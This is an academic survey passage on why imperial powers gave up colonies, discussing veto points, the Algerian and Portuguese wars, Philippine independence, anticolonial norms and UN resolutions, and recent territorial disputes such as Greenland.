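In *Ending Empire*, Spruyt (2005) argues that fragmented political systems have more veto points, which are institutions or groups able to block a change of policy. This gives hard-liners more chances to block concessions to nationalists, making violent conflict more likely.

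Suppose a concession needs the consent of every party in the cabinet, and each party independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. A single-party government then has an 80 per cent chance of making the concession, but a coalition of five has only about a 33 per cent chance. Blocked concessions also harm the next round of talks, because nationalists learn that the metropole's negotiators cannot deliver what they promise, and moderates lose support to those who favour fighting.

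Few institutions in Britain could block withdrawal. One party usually governed alone with a majority in the House of Commons, and the army obeyed ministers. White settlers in Kenya had allies among Conservative politicians but no seats in Parliament. When the Colonial Secretary, Iain Macleod, moved Kenya towards majority rule in 1960, the Conservative Lord Salisbury attacked him bitterly, but the policy went ahead. Miles Kahler's *Decolonization in Britain and France* (1984) puts more weight on parties. The British Conservatives contained the quarrel within one party, while on the French right several parties competed for nationalist voters. Southern Rhodesia was different because its white minority had governed itself since 1923 and had its own armed forces. In 1965 it declared independence rather than accept majority rule, and Britain could not make it back down.

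In the Netherlands no party governed alone, and the 1949 agreement to transfer sovereignty to Indonesia needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, so a minority could defeat it. To get the votes, the government kept western New Guinea, a thinly populated territory of almost no economic value to the Dutch. It kept the territory until 1962, even after the dispute led Indonesia to seize Dutch businesses. Spruyt cites the historian Lambert Giebels, who suggests that some opponents of leaving Indonesia, including the former prime minister Pieter Gerbrandy, considered a coup.

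Portugal does not fit the theory well, because a dictatorship with no competing parties held out longest. But a dictator also depends on people who can remove him. In April 1961 the defence minister, Júlio Botelho Moniz, tried to force out the prime minister, António Salazar, and look for a political settlement in Africa, but Salazar dismissed him first. Marcelo Caetano, who succeeded Salazar in 1968, spoke of autonomy for the colonies, but the president, Admiral Américo Tomás, could dismiss him and sided with opponents of concessions.

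Researchers can count parties and parliamentary chambers in advance, but they often cannot tell who holds power inside a dictatorship until someone uses it. This makes it easy to find a veto point after the event wherever a metropole refused to leave. The veto argument also applies only where the government wants to make concessions, and Salazar did not.

### Algeria, 1954–62

France began conquering Algeria in 1830 and later made its northern part into French departments. In 1954 about a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. In *Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1993), the political scientist Ian Lustick distinguished two thresholds in how a metropole thinks about such a territory. Below both, politicians who propose leaving risk only losing office. Past the lower threshold, they also risk a violent challenge to the constitution. Past the higher one, hardly anyone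 can imagine leaving, and governments do not calculate the cost of staying, just as, in Spruyt's example, Paris would not calculate the value of Burgundy.

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had just taken France out of Indochina, but he told the National Assembly that a similar separation of Algeria was inconceivable. The Fourth Republic's constitution, in force since 1946, gave him little freedom to act in any case. Proportional representation produced an Assembly of many parties, and a cabinet could fall if a few dozen deputies changed sides. Six cabinets held office between the start of the revolt and May 1958. Mendès France's fell in a debate on North Africa in February 1955. Another fell in September 1957 over a law that would have given Algeria limited autonomy and put Europeans and Muslims on a single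 electoral roll. Another fell in April 1958 over British and American mediation between France and Tunisia.

Settlers could also block policy through street protest. Guy Mollet, a Socialist, became prime minister in early 1956 after campaigning for peace. When he visited Algiers on 6 February, a European crowd pelted him with tomatoes, and he dropped General Georges Catroux, his choice as minister for Algeria, whom the settlers considered too liberal. Mollet then obtained special powers from the Assembly and sent conscripts. The number of French soldiers in Algeria rose from fewer than 100,000 at the start of the revolt to about 400,000 by the end of 1956. Many officers had fought in Indochina and were determined not to lose again. In 1957 paratroopers destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers, using torture on a large scale.

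On 13 May 1958, a crowd stormed the government offices in Algiers as the Assembly prepared to approve a prime minister whom settlers suspected of wanting to negotiate. General Jacques Massu headed a committee that demanded a government determined to keep Algeria. Paratroopers from Algeria seized Corsica eleven days later, and officers planned a landing near Paris. On 1 June the Assembly made Charles de Gaulle prime minister, and it soon authorized him to prepare a new constitution.

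De Gaulle's constitution removed most of the veto points that had paralysed his predecessors. The president could dissolve the Assembly, call referendums and take emergency powers. A cabinet fell only if an absolute majority of deputies voted against it. In September 1958 about 79 per cent of voters in metropolitan France approved the constitution, and de Gaulle became the first president under it.

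The officers who had brought de Gaulle back to power expected him to keep Algeria, and in 1959 he let them mount an offensive that badly weakened the FLN's fighting units. But that September he offered Algerians a choice that included independence. In January 1961 he asked voters to approve self-determination, and 75 per cent of those in metropolitan France did. Four retired generals seized Algiers in April. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow rebel officers, and the revolt collapsed within days. A ceasefire followed in March 1962. In April about 91 per cent of voters in metropolitan France accepted the settlement, and in July Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence.

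About 25,000 French soldiers and nearly 3,000 European civilians died in the Algerian War. More than a third of the soldiers died from accidents or illness. Most historians put Algerian deaths between 250,000 and 400,000, while the Algerian government has claimed 1.5 million. Most of the European settlers fled in 1962. Algerians killed many thousands of the *harkis*, Muslims who had fought for France.

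The Fourth Republic's failure to make even modest concessions fits Spruyt's theory very well. The next four years are less clear, because France changed both its leader and its constitution within a few months in 1958. De Gaulle faced few veto points after that, yet the war lasted until 1962. Having fewer veto points made it possible for him to leave, but a president who wanted to keep Algeria could have used the same powers to stay.

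### Why strong states lose small wars

France left Algeria even though it was not losing on the battlefield. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack explained such outcomes by how much each side had at stake. The FLN could not invade France, so France's survival was never in question, while the FLN was fighting for everything it wanted. A government in France's position cannot easily justify using all its strength, because the war competes with wages, schools and careers, and citizens can oppose it without seeming to side with an invader. The insurgents need only survive and keep inflicting losses until people in the metropole start to quarrel about whether to continue.

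Mack's argument implies that casualties alone do not turn a public against a war. France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War and kept fighting, because the German army was on its soil. The argument also helps to explain the settlers' violence, since the Algerian War was optional for France but not for them. After the generals' revolt failed, settler extremists in the Secret Army Organisation turned to bombing and murder in both Algeria and France.

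Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), which covers France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam, adds a second mechanism. An army can reduce its losses by shelling villages, torturing prisoners and moving populations, or it can fight more selectively and lose more soldiers. An educated minority objects to the brutality, and families object to the deaths. A democratic government depends on both groups for soldiers, taxes and votes. In 1958 the French government seized a book in which the journalist Henri Alleg described his torture by paratroopers. In 1960, 121 intellectuals signed a manifesto defending men who refused to serve. France sent well over a million conscripts to Algeria, which gave many households a direct interest in the argument that they would mostly lack if the forces were automated.

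Merom chose three wars that democracies lost, which makes it hard to tell how often they lose such wars. Britain used camps and hangings in Kenya and won. The United States suppressed the Philippine nationalists in a war that killed more than 4,000 Americans, and voters re-elected President William McKinley in 1900 while the fighting continued. But both wars used far fewer soldiers than Algeria, and the Americans who fought in the Philippines were volunteers, which fits Merom's emphasis on what the state needs from its people. French voters approved each of de Gaulle's moves by large majorities after he had made them, but they had not forced any earlier government to make such a move.

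### The army that ended Portugal's wars

Under Salazar, Portuguese citizens could not vote the government out or openly campaign against the war in Africa. By the early 1970s Portugal, a country of about nine million people, had roughly 150,000 soldiers in Angola, Mozambique and Portuguese Guinea, many of them African. Military spending took around two fifths of the state budget in some years. Conscripts could spend two years or more in Africa, and more than 100,000 young men avoided the draft, often by emigrating to France. Between 8,000 and 9,000 soldiers on the Portuguese side died.

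The regime's own officers eventually turned against it. A 1973 decree gave wartime conscript officers a faster route into the regular corps, and career captains organised to protect their seniority. Many had served several tours in Africa and no longer believed the army could win. In February 1974 General António de Spínola, a former governor of Guinea, published a book arguing that the wars had no military solution. On 25 April the captains overthrew Caetano with hardly any bloodshed.

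Voters had almost no part in the decision to leave. Portugal recognised the colonies' right to independence in July 1974 but did not hold free elections until April 1975. Spínola, now president, wanted a slower process that might keep the territories in a federation, but the younger officers refused to keep fighting for one, and he resigned in September. By the end of 1975 all the African colonies were independent. Spruyt notes that scholars have treated democratisation as at least a contributing cause of Portugal's withdrawal, but it was more a result of the war than a cause of its end.

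### American farmers and the Philippines

The most influential American interests wanted to give up the Philippines. From 1909 most Philippine goods entered the United States duty-free, and by the early 1930s Americans bought more than three quarters of the islands' exports. Once the Depression began, sugar growers, and banks that had lent to Cuban sugar producers, wanted Philippine sugar to face tariffs. Dairy farmers objected to duty-free coconut oil, a cheap substitute for butterfat. Trade unions and anti-Asian politicians in California wanted to stop Filipino migration to the mainland, which was unrestricted because Filipinos were American nationals. In January 1930 white mobs attacked Filipino farm workers at Watsonville, California.

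Congress passed an independence law in January 1933 over President Herbert Hoover's veto, but the Philippine legislature rejected it. A revised law, the Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934, provided for independence after a ten-year transition. It immediately limited Filipino immigration to 50 people a year, although the islands were still American territory. It also capped duty-free imports of Philippine sugar, coconut oil and cordage, and provided for export taxes to prepare for full tariffs. The islands became independent on schedule in July 1946, despite more than three years of Japanese occupation.

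Farm and labour interests probably had more effect on when the United States granted Philippine independence than on whether it did. Congress had promised eventual independence in 1916, Filipino politicians had lobbied for it for years, and some American strategists thought the islands could not be defended against Japan. The United States also kept its influence after independence. A 1946 law restored free trade for eight years and gave American investors the same rights as Filipinos, and a 1947 agreement let American forces use military bases there for 99 years.

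Trade preferences can also create support for independence within the metropole. In Bonfatti's model, a metropole gains by keeping rivals out of a colony's market. But Philippine producers had free entry to the American market, and the American producers who competed with them lobbied for Philippine independence.

Strang (1994), in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, argues that as citizens in the metropole gained political and social rights, the gap between them and colonial subjects grew harder to defend. Metropoles were unwilling to extend full membership to the colonised, but they were also reluctant to crush movements built on their own political ideas. American opponents of Filipino migration resisted extending full membership, and so did France. Under full equality, with seats allocated by population, Algerian Muslims would have held about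 one seat in six in the French parliament, and their share was bound to rise. De Gaulle did not want this, and he doubted that nine million Muslims could become French.

### Do democracies leave more peacefully?

Szostak's *Unprecedented Development* credits democratic institutions in Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands with turning public doubts about empire into policy, often without much violence. Spruyt's argument, however, suggests that democracies with many veto points find it harder to withdraw. Elman's *Democracy and Conflict Resolution* (2014) collects studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict on whether features of democracy can hinder a settlement.

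Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, analysed statistically whether imperial states and their colonies went to war on the way to independence between 1900 and 1994. They measured how democratic each side was, treating limits on the executive, political competition and mass participation separately. They also included the balance of power between the two sides and whether the imperial state was in decline.

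Democratic metropoles were significantly less likely to fight their colonies, while the colony's own regime made no significant difference. The effect seemed to come mainly from limits on the executive, and neither mass politics nor party competition explained it well. This counts against Szostak's account, which relies heavily on public opinion. War was more likely when metropole and colony were closer in strength, but less likely when the imperial state was declining. The last result suggests that decline did not generally lead metropoles to fight harder for their remaining colonies.

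Goldsmith and He seem to contradict Spruyt, because a limit on the executive closely resembles a veto point. Much of the conflict disappears if a veto protects existing policy. A government that has to ask parliament for money and conscripts may never start a colonial war, but once the army is fighting, or the law already treats the territory as part of the nation, the same parliament can stop the government from conceding. The studies also differ in that Spruyt mainly compares democracies with each other, while Goldsmith and He compare democracies with other regimes. Both can therefore be right if France resisted withdrawal more than Britain but less than Portugal. Few democracies had colonies, and Britain ruled more of them than any other democracy, so its particular habits may account for part of Goldsmith and He's statistical result.

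### An elite that keeps an empire for its own sake

Corneo starts from the opposite puzzle. Corneo (2024), in *Economic Growth and Imperialism*, reads the record as showing that powers rarely give up an empire until force or internal conflict makes them, and asks why growing prosperity does not make them stop sooner. The model has one dominant state, which in each generation can demand a tribute from a weaker one. Usually the weaker state pays or quickly loses. With a small probability q, a war goes badly, the dominant state gets nothing, and a fraction μ of its people die. Making the demand is worthwhile approximately when

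δ/y > μ · q/(1−q) · value of a life/y

where δ is the tribute and y is income per head. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption means less to them, so the value they place on staying alive rises faster than their income. The right-hand side therefore grows without limit, and sooner or later the state stops demanding tribute. Safer armies and faster-growing tributes only postpone this. So does rule by an elite that takes more than its share of the spoils and runs less risk of dying, as long as its risk isn't zero.

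Corneo then assumes that the elite cares about its self-image. Parents raise their children to value the policy they expect the children to follow, but can shift values only by a limited amount, η, in one generation. If the elite starts with a fully imperial ideology, empire persists forever when the concern for self-esteem, κ, is at least qμū/(1−qμ−η), where ū measures the basic value of being alive. If the elite starts with a less imperial ideology, this condition is necessary but may not be sufficient.

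In Corneo's two numerical examples, the first elite comes from parents who disapproved of empire. There is a 10 per cent chance of a lost war, which would kill 1 per cent of the people. Income doubles in each generation, the tribute is always 4 per cent of income, η is 0.5 and κ is 0.01. The examples differ only in ū, so the threshold for κ is about 0.002 in one and 0.020 in the other. The table extends the calculation to show the smallest tribute, as a share of income, for which the elite would keep the empire.

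| Generation | Income | Low value of life (ū = 1) | High value of life (ū = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4 | −1.9% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 8 | −3.7% | 4.3% |

In the first case, the elite begins with an empire because it is profitable, but by generation 2 it would keep the empire even at a loss of almost 2 per cent of income. In the second case, the required tribute rises above 4 per cent in generation 3, and the elite gives up the empire.

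Ordinary citizens have little reason to intervene. However rich they become, ending the empire never raises their welfare by more than qμ/(1−qμ), which is about 0.1 per cent with these numbers. Corneo expects serious opposition only in a rich country where citizens are politically engaged, take pride or shame in foreign policy, and care about the people their state harms. He suggests the American movement against the Vietnam War as a possible example. The figure is low partly because it spreads the risk of death evenly across the population. In Algeria and Portuguese Africa, men of military age bore most of that risk and had far more than 0.1 per cent to gain.

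Britain left most of its African colonies without losing a war in them, and the French voted to leave Algeria when their army had the upper hand. Portugal under Salazar, by contrast, kept fighting. He insisted that Portugal was one nation spread over several continents, and in 1965 he described it as fighting "proudly alone". By then its colonial wars were consuming money that Portugal, one of the poorest countries in Western Europe, badly needed.

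In Corneo's model, the elite always stays in power, however heavy the burden its policy places on the people who carry it out. But in Portugal, captains in the regime's own army, who faced another tour in Africa, overthrew Salazar's successors.

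## Norms against colonial rule

Salazar's pride in the empire helps explain why Portugal kept paying for it. Rulers can also come to be ashamed of an empire, or find that other governments no longer accept it. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink describe decolonization as driven by a strongly normative agenda that aimed to change how both the former rulers and the new states understood themselves.

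### How a norm could move a government

A norm can change what leaders want. Clement Attlee sat on a commission on India's constitution in the late 1920s and favoured Indian self-government for years before he became prime minister. By the time he could act on this, British rule in India was already failing, so nobody can say how much his conviction mattered. The effect of conviction is hard to isolate in almost every case, because leaders rarely give up a territory on principle while it is peaceful and cheap to govern.

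Shame can influence leaders who have not changed their minds about colonial rule, if they care what their critics think. In March 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp in Kenya beat eleven prisoners to death, and officials at first blamed the drinking water. The Conservative MP Enoch Powell insisted in the House of Commons that Britain could not apply a lower standard in Africa than at home. Iain Macleod, who became Colonial Secretary that October, later said that Hola had convinced him of the need for swift change in Kenya.

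Opponents of colonial rule also use norms as arguments, as when African deputies and trade unions cited French promises of equality to demand equal pay. In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Churchill and Roosevelt endorsed the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. Churchill told the Commons a month later that they had been thinking mainly of European countries under Nazi rule, but nationalists in Africa and Asia kept quoting the Charter against Britain.

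Other governments can also make recognition, trade or aid depend on a state's conduct. This pressure can work even if the target doesn't believe in the norm, but only if losing these things harms it. When the white minority in Southern Rhodesia declared independence in 1965, no state formally recognised the new state, but South Africa kept it supplied, and Rhodesia held out for fourteen years.

### Crawford, Jackson and Philpott

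Crawford's *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) makes the boldest claim, that ethical arguments, rather than power politics or economics, explain decolonization. She defines an ethical argument as an attempt to persuade others, without force, that a course of action is right and that they ought to follow it. Her account begins with the campaigns against slavery and forced labour, which made ordinary colonial practices look abnormal. Defenders of empire then had to justify what they had taken for granted. They answered that Europeans ruled as trustees for peoples who would one day govern themselves, which allowed critics to ask when that day would come.

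The political scientist Robert Jackson argues in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* that many new states, particularly in Africa, were independent largely because other governments accepted them as sovereign. They had what he calls negative sovereignty, an external right to self-determination, but did not yet have much positive sovereignty, the capacity to govern. In *The Weight of Ideas in Decolonization*, he applies the argument to the colonial powers. Once most governments had changed their minds about who was entitled to a state, he argues, a colonial power could have a strong army and still lack a recognised right to rule.

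The Congo illustrates Jackson's point. Belgium left on 30 June 1960, and the army mutinied within a week. In July the mining province of Katanga seceded with Belgian help. Katanga had plenty of revenue, and arguably more of a working government than the rest of the country. Yet Raustiala recounts in *Who Gets A Nation?* that hardly anyone supported its independence at the UN General Assembly that autumn. Most of the new states thought self-determination belonged to the whole of a former colony.

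Daniel Philpott's *Revolutions in Sovereignty* (2001) describes two ways ideas end empires. First, some people reflect on a new idea and change their minds. Second, these people use votes, protest or rebellion to make the old policy harder to maintain for leaders who have not. Philpott thinks Britain gave up its colonies more easily than France did because it had long described self-government as the purpose of its rule, while French governments thought of the colonies as parts of one republic.

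The three scholars therefore differ on whether leaders' own beliefs had to change. In Crawford's account, arguments must have changed what people in the metropole believed was right. In Jackson's, ministers could privately remain imperialists as long as other governments had stopped accepting empire. Philpott's theory allows leaders to respond purely to costs, which makes it easier to defend but hard to separate from explanations based on resistance and domestic politics. The Algerian war fits his theory because nationalist ideas motivated the fighters, but it also fits an account in which France left because the war was expensive. Crawford's claim that power and economics do not explain decolonization seems too strong, given how weak Britain's finances and its administration in India were by 1947.

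### From "sacred trust" to a right to independence

The victors of the First World War wrote trusteeship into international law. In Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919), they called the welfare of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilisation". Each state that governed a territory under a League mandate had to send an annual report to a commission in Geneva, which also received petitions from the inhabitants. The commission could embarrass a government but not overrule it. Iraq, a British mandate, became independent in 1932, but South Africa governed its mandate, South West Africa (now Namibia), almost as a province. The victors did not put any of their own colonies under the system.

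The UN Charter of 1945 included the self-determination of peoples among the organisation's principles, but Raustiala notes that few of those involved thought it was or should be a central aim. The architects of the UN's headquarters in New York planned for about twenty additional members. Under Chapter XI, every state with colonies accepted a duty to develop self-government in them and to send the UN regular information about conditions there. The Charter mentioned independence as a goal only for the trust territories, which were mostly former mandates.

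The duty to report led to arguments about what counted as a colony. Belgium proposed that any right to self-determination should also cover minorities within states, including Black Americans and the Soviet nationalities. The other governments did not take this up. In Resolution 1541 of December 1960, the General Assembly instead presumed that a territory was a colony if it was geographically separate from the state ruling it and ethnically or culturally distinct. This definition left out land empires such as the Soviet Union's. Portugal had renamed its colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951 and insisted it had none, but the Assembly listed them anyway.

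On 14 December 1960, a day before it adopted Resolution 1541, the Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which went much further than the Charter. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed a declaration against colonialism in September, and 43 African and Asian states sponsored the version that passed. The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. President Eisenhower had the American delegation abstain after Macmillan appealed to him personally.

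Under the older idea of trusteeship, a metropole judged when a people was ready to govern itself, and it could always decide that they were not. In Resolution 1514 (1960), the UN General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence" and demanded immediate steps to transfer all powers to the inhabitants, without conditions. In 1954, a UN mission suggested that Tanganyika, a British trust territory, could be independent within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain rejected that timetable as much too fast, but Tanganyika became independent in December 1961.

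Resolution 1514 came too late to cause the busiest year of decolonization. All seventeen African colonies that became independent in 1960 had done so by the end of November, and sixteen of them already had seats in the Assembly when it voted. These new states helped to form the majority behind the resolution. Its effect is easier to see in the territories that were still dependent. In 2019 the International Court of Justice treated the resolution as a statement of customary law when it advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over the islands and to pay about £100 million a year to keep the military base on Diego Garcia for 99 years. No army had threatened to take the islands, but British officials did fear that legal challenges could disrupt the base.

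### What the dates of independence prove

Political scientists who study norms rely heavily on David Strang's two statistical studies of when colonies became independent. The first, published in 1990, covered colonial dependencies from 1870 to 1987. As Wimmer and Feinstein summarise it, Strang found that colonies were more likely to become independent when one state dominated the world, when the country ruling them had a weaker navy, when other colonies in the same empire had already become independent, and after the UN's 1960 declaration on colonial independence. The 1991 study also found that each new state made independence more likely for the remaining colonies worldwide.

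Strang found that a colony's independence depended heavily on the date and hardly at all on the colony's age, which undermines the trustees' story that colonies left as they completed a period of preparation. French traders settled at Saint-Louis in Senegal in 1659, while France conquered Mauritania only in the early twentieth century, yet both became independent in 1960. Luanda, which the Portuguese founded in 1576, stayed under Portuguese rule until 1975.

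The finding is much weaker as evidence for a norm. A variable that is 0 for every colony before the declaration and 1 afterwards also reflects everything else that changed at about the same time. Wimmer and Feinstein mention American power, the growth of the world economy and the declining popularity of empire in Britain and France. Their estimates also leave much unexplained. With their other measures held constant, the yearly odds that a territory became a nation-state were about three times as high in 1956–65 as in 1946–55. They were higher still in 1986–95, mostly because of Soviet and Yugoslav republics that the UN had never counted as colonies. These estimates are imprecise, but a norm against overseas rule cannot explain the 1986–95 peak.

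Wimmer and Feinstein also tested two ways a norm might spread. Territories whose metropoles belonged to more international organisations were not significantly more likely to become nation-states, which is some evidence against the idea that governments learned the norm through membership. The other test used the worldwide number of nation-states, which rose so steadily that the model could not separate its effect from the passage of time. That result is therefore not evidence for or against the norm's influence.

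Comparing metropoles might be more informative than comparing dates. In *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* (1992), Strang argues that popular sovereignty, the idea that political authority comes from the people, contributes to decolonisation. Under a king, people in Lima and Seville were all subjects, but a state that derives its authority from a people has to justify excluding the colonised from it. Metropoles based on popular sovereignty also tended to create colonial legislatures, where local politicians could demand autonomy. Strang finds that the British, French and American empires dissolved because of this tension between popular sovereignty and colonial rule, while the Spanish and Portuguese empires dissolved because of external pressure.

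Five empires is a small sample, however, and the first three metropoles were also richer. Popular sovereignty can also strengthen resistance to withdrawal. In his encyclopedia entry *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, Strang notes that France resisted more firmly than Britain because it aimed to assimilate its colonies into a single republic, while Britain's empire already allowed local autonomy. He also expects the differences between empires to blur once the whole world accepts popular sovereignty, which is plausible but makes his theory hard to test after 1945.

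### The United States in the Caribbean, 1928–36

The United States was much stronger than its dependents around the Caribbean, and after Germany's defeat in 1918 no rival could replace it there. In 1928 American marines were occupying Haiti, where they had landed in 1915, and fighting Augusto Sandino's guerrillas in Nicaragua. The Platt Amendment, which Washington had made Cuba include in its constitution in 1901, allowed the United States to intervene in Cuba to preserve order.

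At a conference of American states in Havana in early 1928, Latin American delegates proposed a rule that no state could intervene in the internal affairs of another. Charles Evans Hughes, who led the American delegation, defended temporary intervention where a government had broken down, and the proposal failed. Latin American governments brought it back at Montevideo in December 1933, and the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, accepted it with a reservation. At Buenos Aires in 1936, the United States accepted a similar rule without a reservation.

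In December 1929, US marines occupying Haiti fired into a crowd of protesting peasants at Les Cayes and killed at least a dozen. President Herbert Hoover sent a commission, which recommended preparing to withdraw, and the last marines left Haiti in August 1934. They had left Nicaragua in January 1933. A treaty of May 1934 cancelled the Platt Amendment, which had given the United States the right to intervene in Cuba.

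Max Paul Friedman and Tom Long argued in 2015 that Latin American governments deserve much of the credit for the US retreat from intervention, because they had coordinated diplomatic pressure against it for decades. The order of events partly supports them, but Washington also had other reasons to retreat. The Depression made occupations harder to justify to American taxpayers, Congress had turned against the war in Nicaragua, and Roosevelt wanted Latin American markets. Washington also gave up less than the treaties suggest. It kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay and supervised Haiti's finances until 1947. In 1933 it refused to recognise a reforming Cuban government, then recognised its replacement, which the army chief Fulgencio Batista backed, within days of its taking office.

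The norm appears to have made military occupation an embarrassing way to control a neighbour when easier ways were available. The norm had less effect once the United States feared communism in the region. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's government but hid its role, and in 1965 it openly sent troops to the Dominican Republic.

### Did the norm only follow power?

Sceptics think anticolonial ideas won because the strongest states found them convenient. After 1945 both superpowers opposed the European empires, and neither had many overseas colonies to lose. Tesser goes further in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, using recent historical work on empires from 1770 to 1970 to argue that much of the unrest before independence was not nationalist. Local elites often wanted autonomy, and other people wanted equal pay or imperial citizenship. In her account, great powers were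 used to viewing these societies from a distance, so they interpreted the unrest as nationalism and responded by recognising new states, sometimes in a rival's territory.

Tesser's argument weakens Crawford's more than Jackson's, because if officials in London or Washington took a strike or a land dispute as a sign that a nation wanted a state, they were relying on an idea about who is entitled to one. The superpowers' interests don't explain everything either. The United States paid for much of France's war in Indochina and abstained on Resolution 1514, which weak African and Asian states drafted. The debate over whether ideas or decline moved Gorbachev raises the same difficulty, since power can explain why a state needed to change policy without explaining which change it chose.

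Sceptics also point to states that ignored the norm. Portugal rejected it until its own army ended its colonial wars in 1974. In December 1961 India, a leading critic of colonialism, seized the Portuguese colony of Goa. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for Indian withdrawal, and Raustiala writes that Portugal drew the condemnation in the General Assembly. Indonesia took over West Papua from a temporary UN administration in 1963. In 1969 it had about a thousand selected Papuans approve its rule in a supervised "act of free choice", and the General Assembly took note of the result. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, after the Portuguese had left, and annexed it the next year. At least 100,000 people died as a result of the conflict, many from hunger and disease.

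Raustiala sensibly concludes that self-determination in practice mostly meant ending European rule. The norm required territories to pass from European to local governments within their colonial borders, and it offered much less to the peoples inside them. This explains some of the violations. West Papua had been part of the Dutch East Indies, so Indonesia could claim it as that colony's successor, and most governments accepted the claim. Indonesia had no such claim to East Timor, which had been Portuguese, and the UN never recognised the annexation. Goa is harder to explain, because under the same rule it should have become a separate state.

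The norm against colonial rule did not stop Indonesia from invading East Timor, and it became effective only when Indonesia fell into crisis. The UN had refused to recognise the annexation and still regarded Portugal as the legal administering power, so diplomats could reopen the question when Indonesia's economy collapsed in 1998 and its government needed foreign loans. In August 1999, 78.5 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence in a referendum. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the territory, and heavy financial and diplomatic pressure led Indonesia to admit an international force. East Timor became independent in 2002.

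Portugal's defiance also made its colonial wars harder to win. Most governments thought its rule illegitimate, so they could support the guerrillas openly. In November 1973 the UN General Assembly voted 93 to 7, with 30 abstentions, to treat Guinea-Bissau as an independent state under illegal Portuguese occupation, although the Portuguese army still held the capital. The captains who overthrew the regime five months later were responding mainly to the wars.

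The best evidence for Jackson's argument comes from the period after independence. Strang notes that few former dependencies have been recolonised, annexed or merged into other states, although many were too weak to defend themselves. If the norm had only followed power, stronger neighbours should have taken more of them. Gartzke and Rohner argue, however, that poor territories with hostile populations were not worth conquering. The survival of weak but oil-rich states, such as Brunei and the smaller Gulf states, is harder to explain this way and so supports Jackson more, although several of them also had foreign protection.

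### Taking territory in 2025–26

The norm against colonial rule requires states to give up their dependents, and a separate norm against taking territory by force makes it harder to acquire new ones. Governments can invoke either norm against the other, as India did when it cited Portuguese colonialism to justify seizing Goa in 1961. Russia justified its annexation of Crimea in 2014 as self-determination for the people who lived there, and in September 2022 it claimed four more Ukrainian regions after staged referendums. Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the UN, had rejected this kind of argument in February 2022, telling the Security Council that African states had settled for the borders they inherited because redrawing them along ethnic lines would have meant endless wars.

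In October 2022 the General Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to declare Russia's annexations in Ukraine invalid. A year after the invasion, 38 states besides Russia abstained or voted against a demand that Russia leave Ukraine. Raustiala counts 35 of them as former parts of a European empire. He thinks that many of them did not see the war as colonial because it did not involve Europeans ruling people overseas, and that they also resented Western hypocrisy and remembered Soviet support.

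American policy has since moved further from the norm. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution backed by Ukraine and its European allies, which passed with only 93 votes. An American draft peace plan that November would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. The United States had already recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in 2020. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for Western Saharan autonomy under Moroccan rule as the basis for negotiations.

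President Donald Trump wants Greenland, which was a Danish colony until 1953 and now governs itself within the Danish kingdom. A 2009 law lets its people choose independence. Of Greenlanders polled in January 2025, 85 per cent did not want to join the United States. That month Trump refused to rule out military or economic coercion, and in January 2026 he threatened to impose tariffs on eight European countries until Denmark agreed to sell. He also called Britain's agreement to give up the Chagos Islands an act of "great stupidity" and cited it as a reason to acquire Greenland.

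On 21 January Trump said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariff threat after talks with the head of NATO. Denmark and its allies had based their case on Greenland's right to decide for itself. But European governments were also preparing to retaliate, and American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, so his retreat is weak evidence that the norm restrained him.

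## Rival powers competing for clients

A dependent can use a second power's interest to get better terms without changing sides. Trump's interest in Greenland seems to have made Denmark willing to spend more there. In September 2025 the Danish government agreed to spend another 1.6 billion kroner over four years, mainly on health care and infrastructure.

### What an outside offer changes

A metropole must either keep a dependent's leaders at least as well off as they would be after breaking away or pay to hold the territory by force. If no other power will help, breaking away may mean a damaging revolt and then poverty. A rival can make breaking away much more attractive by offering loans, weapons, a market for exports and diplomatic recognition.

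Suppose ruling a dependent is worth 10 a year to the metropole, and a revolt without outside help would be worth 1 to the dependent's leaders. The metropole gives them 1 and keeps 9. If it granted independence, it would keep a base and most of the trade, worth 8, and the leaders would value governing themselves at 4. The metropole prefers 9 to 8, so it stays. (The leaders might offer to pay for their freedom, but nobody could make them go on paying afterwards.)

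Now a rival offers the leaders a package worth 7 if they change sides. The metropole can match the offer and go on ruling, which leaves it with 3. It can hold the territory by force at a cost of 6, which leaves it with 4. Or it can grant independence, which the leaders value at 4, and add 3 in aid to match the rival's offer, which leaves it with 5. The metropole's best choice is now to grant independence, even though its economy, its army and the territory have not changed. The rival pays nothing, because the leaders don't accept its offer.

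### Indonesia, 1945–49

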